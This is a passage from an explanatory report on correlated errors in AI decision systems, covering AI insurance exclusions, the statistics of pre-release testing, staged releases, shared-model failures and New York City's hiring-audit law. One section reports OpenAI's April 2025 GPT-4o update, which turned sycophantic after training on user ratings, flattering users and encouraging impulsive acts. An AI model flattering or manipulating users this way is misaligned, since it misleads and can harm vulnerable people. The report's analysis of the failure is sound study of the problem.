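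Thousands of claims against one customer are less dangerous to an insurer, because the policy limits what the insurer pays. Many liability policies also treat claims with a common cause as one claim. Suppose the customer pays the first $100,000 of each claim and the insurer pays up to $5 million per claim and $10 million a year. The insurer pays nothing for the 200,000 overcharges of $60 if they are separate claims, because none reaches $100,000, but it pays $5 million if they are one claim. For four lawsuits of $4 million each, it pays $10 million if they are separate and $5 million if they are related. Either side may therefore argue that one faulty model makes all the claims related. Grouping can also assign every claim to the year of the first complaint, and a company that failed to report that complaint may lose its cover for the rest.

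Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies altogether. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains their reasoning with the example of a miscalibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Chubb, a large insurer, tells customers that AI errors can repeat across transactions and make losses more correlated. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon warned, in remarks published by Reinsurance News, that such losses are hard to price and reinsure.

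The concern is reasonable, but these companies also have money at stake. An insurer saves money by narrowing an existing policy and can then sell AI cover separately. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said in October that he could imagine a combination of exclusions and separate AI policies, according to Hemenway's *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (2026). Brokers' interests differ because they have to sell the policies. The chief executive of the broker Marsh said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026).

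Most of the new exclusions use wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers. It published optional forms in July 2025 with a January 2026 edition date. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three main versions for general liability policies, along with a wider exclusion from the insurer Berkley:

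| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
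| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of AI generally |

The standard forms define generative AI as a trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot clearly qualifies. An insurer might argue that a tenant's score is also a "response", but courts have not settled how broadly the wording applies. The answer may not matter for many of the errors that lead to class actions, because general liability policies do not usually cover purely financial losses such as an overcharge or a lost job. Exclusions like Berkley's are a greater threat to companies facing those claims, since policies for professional errors are more likely to cover such losses.

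Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain these exclusions, and regulatory approvals don't provide one because insurers need not use the exclusions they are allowed. TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims. According to reporting by The Information, summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80% of those requests.

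The largest count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. By July 31, 2026, it had found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). An insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 records, so the count does not measure how many insurers or customers are involved. The Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not address AI, which may allow customers to claim.

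The exclusions also extend well beyond correlated losses. A builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a claim connected with it, even if no other builder made the same mistake. An insurer worried only about correlation could cap its total payments for failures of any one model. PYMNTS reports that insurers are moving to cap AI losses in some cybersecurity policies, which suggests that there are workable alternatives to a complete exclusion.

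Specialist policies now offer between $2 million and $50 million of AI cover. That could pay for the lender's $12 million of overcharges but not for $200 million in statutory damages. If the lender has no cover and only $3 million in assets, its borrowers can recover at most a quarter of their losses, even if they win a class action for the full amount. The lender also has less reason to prevent the error, because it can lose no more than $3 million.

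## How testing and release limits would change

A lender with only $3 million to lose may skip a test that would have prevented $12 million in overcharges. Where lawsuits and insurance leave such gaps, a regulator can require companies to look for shared faults before they release a model and to limit the damage from any they miss. Several measures could help, although each has drawbacks and none catches every fault.

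### What an average score leaves out

Suppose the benefits office's model wrongly refuses all claimants who have worked in two countries, 0.2% of the total, and gets every other claim right. If staff test it on 1,000 random files, about two will come from the affected group, so the model will score roughly 99.8%. There is a 14% chance that the sample contains nobody from the group and the score is perfect. If the government then uses the model for ten million claims, it will wrongly refuse 20,000 people, all for the same reason.

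A model that made random mistakes on 0.2% of claims would get the same average score. Staff could tell the two models apart only by examining the failures, and two failures are too few to reveal a pattern.

Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a model fails on a share p of cases, it will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty is the value of p for which

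(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A failure rate at that upper bound would produce about 10,000 errors over ten million decisions, but only about ten in an office that decides 10,000 claims.

The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. It also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real cases. If staff produce 3,000 files by rewording 30 old ones, they may learn little more than they would from 30 tests, for which the limit is about 10%. Similarly, a random sample of 3,000 files includes only about 30 from a group that makes up 1% of claimants, so even if the test finds no failures, the model could still fail nearly one in ten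 people in that group.

A model with an ordinary error rate of 2% will practically never pass 3,000 tests in a row. The rule is therefore useful mainly for specific failures that should almost never happen, such as a fatal dose or a false accusation of fraud.

### Whether testing should grow with volume

A regulator might require enough testing to have a good chance of noticing any system that would make more than 100 errors of a certain kind. By the rule of three, a system that makes 10,000 decisions would then need 300 tests with no such errors, and one that makes ten million would need 300,000. If each test costs $5, testing costs $1,500 for the small system and $1.5 million for the large one, or 15 cents per decision in both cases.

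Benefits also grow with volume. Suppose the model prevents one human error in every hundred decisions. Over ten million decisions it prevents 100,000 errors and might add 10,000 of its own, even after 3,000 tests without an error. Over 10,000 decisions it prevents 100 and might add ten. The ratio is the same, so volume alone is no reason to hold back the larger deployment. Waiting for extra tests also does more harm when more people would have benefited, as the figures on breast screening and driverless cars suggest.

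That objection is a good one against a rule that ties the number of tests directly to volume, but it doesn't mean a large system needs no more testing than a small one. The operator pays for a test once, while finding a fault prevents harm in every later decision. Let each test cost c and each error do harm h, and suppose that n tests, with repair of whatever they reveal, leave an expected failure rate of 1/n. For N decisions, the cost of testing plus the expected harm is

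cn + hN/n

which is lowest when n = √(hN/c). If a test costs $5 and an error does $500 of harm, 10,000 decisions justify 1,000 tests and ten million justify about 31,600. A thousand times as many decisions therefore justify about 32 times as many tests. The number should rise faster if harm grows faster than the number of errors. Much of the extra testing can also take place after a limited release, so it need not delay the benefits for long.

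### Tests that look for repetition

The most familiar test compares error rates between groups. It catches a fault that affects a group someone has defined, if the sample includes enough members whose correct result is known. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If staff check 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level and the model treats them all alike, about five will still look worse off by chance, so staff have to retest those on new files. The comparison will miss the people who worked in two countries if nobody records where claimants worked. Sorting the model's known mistakes by shared features can suggest groups nobody had listed.

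Staff can find some faults without knowing the correct answers by changing one attribute at a time. For example, they might give the model two files with the same total income and entitlement, but with regular pay in one and irregular pay in the other. If the decisions differ, at least one is wrong. Gurrea and Suarez proposed such pairs for age in hiring cases. The method takes little work, but it misses errors that affect both files and can miss those that depend on a combination of attributes. A file with 20 yes-or-no attributes allows 20 single changes, 190 pairs of changes and more than a million combinations. The altered file must also remain plausible. Raising an applicant's age to 60 tests little if the file still shows that she left school in 2018.

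If a model samples its answers, staff can run the same file several times. When a model wrongly refuses a particular claimant 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the error, but ten runs have less than a 3% chance of all missing it. The extra runs need more computing but no more expert judgments on entitlement. However, running 300 files ten times each does not provide 3,000 independent tests, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent answers may still be wrong.

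None of these tests shows whether several companies' models fail the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, use the term "conjunctive error" for when every model in a set misjudges the same case. A lender cannot find out how often this happens from its own records, but a regulator could by running the same set of files through every lender's model.

Such a test would be expensive, because the regulator would need several thousand files with known answers and access to rival companies' models. It would also have to keep the files secret, or vendors could train on them. The test would miss faults in real credit reports unless the files included them. Even a clear result would not settle which lender should change its model, since each may be as accurate as the law requires. One practical response would be to have a person who does not see the models'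 scores review the case of anyone refused by several lenders.

### Release rules

Tests before release can't cover everything, so an operator can also limit how many people a hidden fault reaches. In a staged release, the model starts with a small share of cases and gets more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the government processes ten million claims a year and doubles the model's share every week, starting at 1%. The model reaches full use after seven weeks. By the end of the fourth week, it will have wrongly refused about 58 people who worked in two countries, compared with about 1,540 if it had handled every claim from the start. The staged release gives up the benefits of about 5.7 weeks of full use.

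The early stages must include a representative sample of cases. If the office starts with simple claims or a single inland town, it may see no claims from people who have worked abroad. A short trial also catches a fault only if somebody can notice it. In this example, the model wrongly refuses only about four people who have worked abroad in the first week. If one in ten wrongly refused people appeals, the office will probably receive no appeals about the fault that week.

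The operator should write down what result will stop the release, before anyone has a reason to explain a bad one away. The measure used must also get worse when the model does, which rules out one like the amount of money Robodebt recovered.

Keeping old versions lets the operator return to one of them, known as a rollback, without waiting for a repair. The operator can use logs of which version decided each case to identify whom to compensate, and the Massachusetts settlement requires Earnest to keep such records. The main drawbacks are the storage needed and the privacy risk of holding personal files for years. A rollback also brings back any faults the old version had, and it doesn't correct decisions already made.

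Appeals can reveal faults that no test covered, if the office counts them by reason. Suppose an appeal about foreign earnings normally succeeds once every two months, and then five succeed in a single month. Chance alone would produce five or more about once in 6,000 months. An office that tracked 100 reasons this way would have a false alarm about once every five years, which is a modest burden. After an alarm, staff should examine similar files that nobody appealed. The method is weak where few people appeal, as with UnitedHealthcare's patients, and it could miss a group whose members are less likely than others to appeal.

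### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's mistake with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows how tests and release rules can both fall short. The company began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, all with the same default personality.

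OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what went wrong. Engineers had tested several changes separately, found each one promising and combined them. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

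The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and no test in the release process measured it. Yet OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's document on how its models should behave has an entire section on the subject.

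OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People tend to approve of answers that flatter them, so the fault could raise the score that was supposed to reveal it. With 1,000 users, a result of 55% in favour of the new version has a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 users the error is about 0.16. The larger test measures more precisely how many people prefer the new version, but not whether it encourages them to do something harmful.

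After the release, OpenAI watched the results for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27 that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could respond quickly because it still had a working older version and did not have to understand the fault before switching back.

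OpenAI then changed its release rules:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- The release process will include tests for sycophancy, and hands-on testing will carry more weight.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

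These changes address the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers, but they do not include a slower release to ordinary users. The update reached everyone about two days before OpenAI recognised the problem. If the company had limited the update to a tenth of its users until that Sunday, the other nine-tenths would never have had the faulty version, and 50 million weekly users would still have been enough to reveal the fault. The volunteer stage is only a partial substitute, because people who sign up to test software may differ from people who ask a chatbot for advice in a crisis.

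### Making models fail on different people

A regulator could also accept that models will make errors and try to keep those errors from falling on the same people. The simplest way is to buy models from different suppliers, but the leaderboard results of Kim and colleagues suggest that those models may still make the same errors.

Cohen and colleagues ask whether several lenders can train separate models on one shared set of data and still avoid refusing the same people. Their November 2026 paper is mathematical and includes no tests on real decisions. Let q be the probability that a newly trained model misjudges a particular applicant, and let k be the number of lenders. If each lender trains on its own independent data, the chance that all of them misjudge her is qᵏ.

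When the lenders share data, whether another model repeats an error depends on what caused it. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. If those choices caused the error, retraining with new ones may correct it. But if the data are misleading about the applicant, every model will probably make the same mistake.

The main result concerns training methods whose prediction about a given person rarely depends on which sample of data they receive, as long as the random choices stay the same. Let ρ now be the chance that two samples lead to different predictions (a different quantity from the error correlation). If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1−√ρ of possible datasets,

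chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Suppose q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01. Then, for at least nine datasets in ten, the chance that five models all misjudge the applicant is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the five lenders all used copies of one model, the chance would be 10% on average. A stable method can produce varied errors because, if the data hardly affect the prediction, most errors must come from the random choices, and each lender makes its own.

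These methods need a great deal of data, and the amount rises at least roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore think it is usually more practical to divide the data and train each model on a different part. They cite an earlier theorem that gives two models trained on separate halves of the data a better worst-case guarantee against failing together than a single model trained on all the data has against failing alone. However, each model sees only half the examples, so a lender may have to accept a less accurate model to benefit people its rivals also assess.

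Neither approach helps someone whose kind of case is missing from the data. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, if a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random training set of 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of containing none of its members. However many models there are, they may then all refuse everyone in the group. Doubling the data to 6,000 people reduces the chance of missing the group to about 0.25%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid the need for extra data.

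Their guarantees also assume that the training examples have the right answers. If the lenders train their models on the decisions of loan officers who shared a prejudice, dividing the files among the lenders will not remove it.

Many companies start from the same large general model and adapt it, which is another source of shared error. Suppose half of the available starting models give a lender a 2% chance of misjudging a certain applicant and the other half give a 38% chance, so the average is 20%. If three lenders each pick a starting model at random, all three will misjudge her 0.8% of the time. If they share one randomly chosen model, the figure is 2.7%, even if they adapt it independently. A regulator that wants varied errors may therefore need to ask which model each product is built on as well as who sells it.

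Employers could also randomise close decisions. Suppose ten employers share a model with a pass mark of 70, but a difference of five points means little. An applicant who scores 68 fails at all ten. If each employer instead gives everyone between 65 and 75 a chance of passing that rises evenly from 0 to 100%, she has a 30% chance at each, and all ten turn her down less than 3% of the time. Employers lose little if the scores in that range are mostly noise. They also get a deliberate experiment of the kind Hedden and Raghavan discuss, because they hire some people who would have missed the fixed mark.

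Randomising does not help an applicant who deserves a score of 80 and receives 40 because of a systematic error. It would also be wrong for benefits, where the law determines who is entitled and a claimant should not have to win a draw. An office can send close claims to experienced staff instead.

### What New York's audit law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, is one of the few laws that already require a test for group differences. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent auditor to calculate the share of applicants the tool selects in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and in each combination of them. The auditor then divides each category's rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of one group and 50% of the group with the highest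 rate, the first group's ratio is 0.8. Employers must publish the results and may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

The audit can reveal a large gap between the groups it covers, and it is fairly cheap because nobody has to decide who deserved the job. Without that judgment, though, it doesn't measure errors. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1, even though it ignored their qualifications. The rule leaves out age and disability, so an audit could not have revealed the age bias that Derek Mobley alleges. The rule also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

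Small groups can be overlooked here too. An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the applicants, though the summary must still give the category's size and selection rate. In the rule's own example, the lowest ratio among the combined categories is 0.789, for Native American women. An auditor could omit it because they make up only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%. One reason for the exception is that a single decision can change a small group's ratio considerably. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But finding out whether the tool treats the group fairly would require collecting more cases, not omitting the ratio.

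The rule lets a vendor combine data from several employers, which makes the groups larger but can hide faults in customised versions. Suppose one employer's version selects 60% of men and 40% of women, another's selects 40% of men and 60% of women, and both employers have the same number of applicants, half of them women. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 at each employer but 1.00 in the combined data. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so an employer that interviews only the top tenth could reject nearly every woman and still publish a ratio of 1.00.

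The rule does not require employers to take any of the other measures: changing one attribute at a time, repeating runs, releasing a tool in stages or comparing it with their competitors' tools. Nor must they order a new audit when the vendor updates the model, whereas Earnest must retest. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs and corrections for most hiring systems. Connecticut encourages testing without prescribing a method. According to Mills, employers there have been unable since October 2026 to cite an AI tool as a defence against a discrimination claim, but the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account.

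Enforcement of New York's law has also been weak. The State Comptroller examined the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that ignored the law altogether.

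The agency relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that it had received no significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

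Mayuga said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were very unlikely to find such evidence.

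That position may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The agency also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale defends companies in such investigations, so it has some interest in stressing the risk, but the agency did lack such analysts when it missed most of the problems in those 32 audits. More staff would not widen the rule, which would still allow a tool that failed older applicants or everyone with an irregular career.
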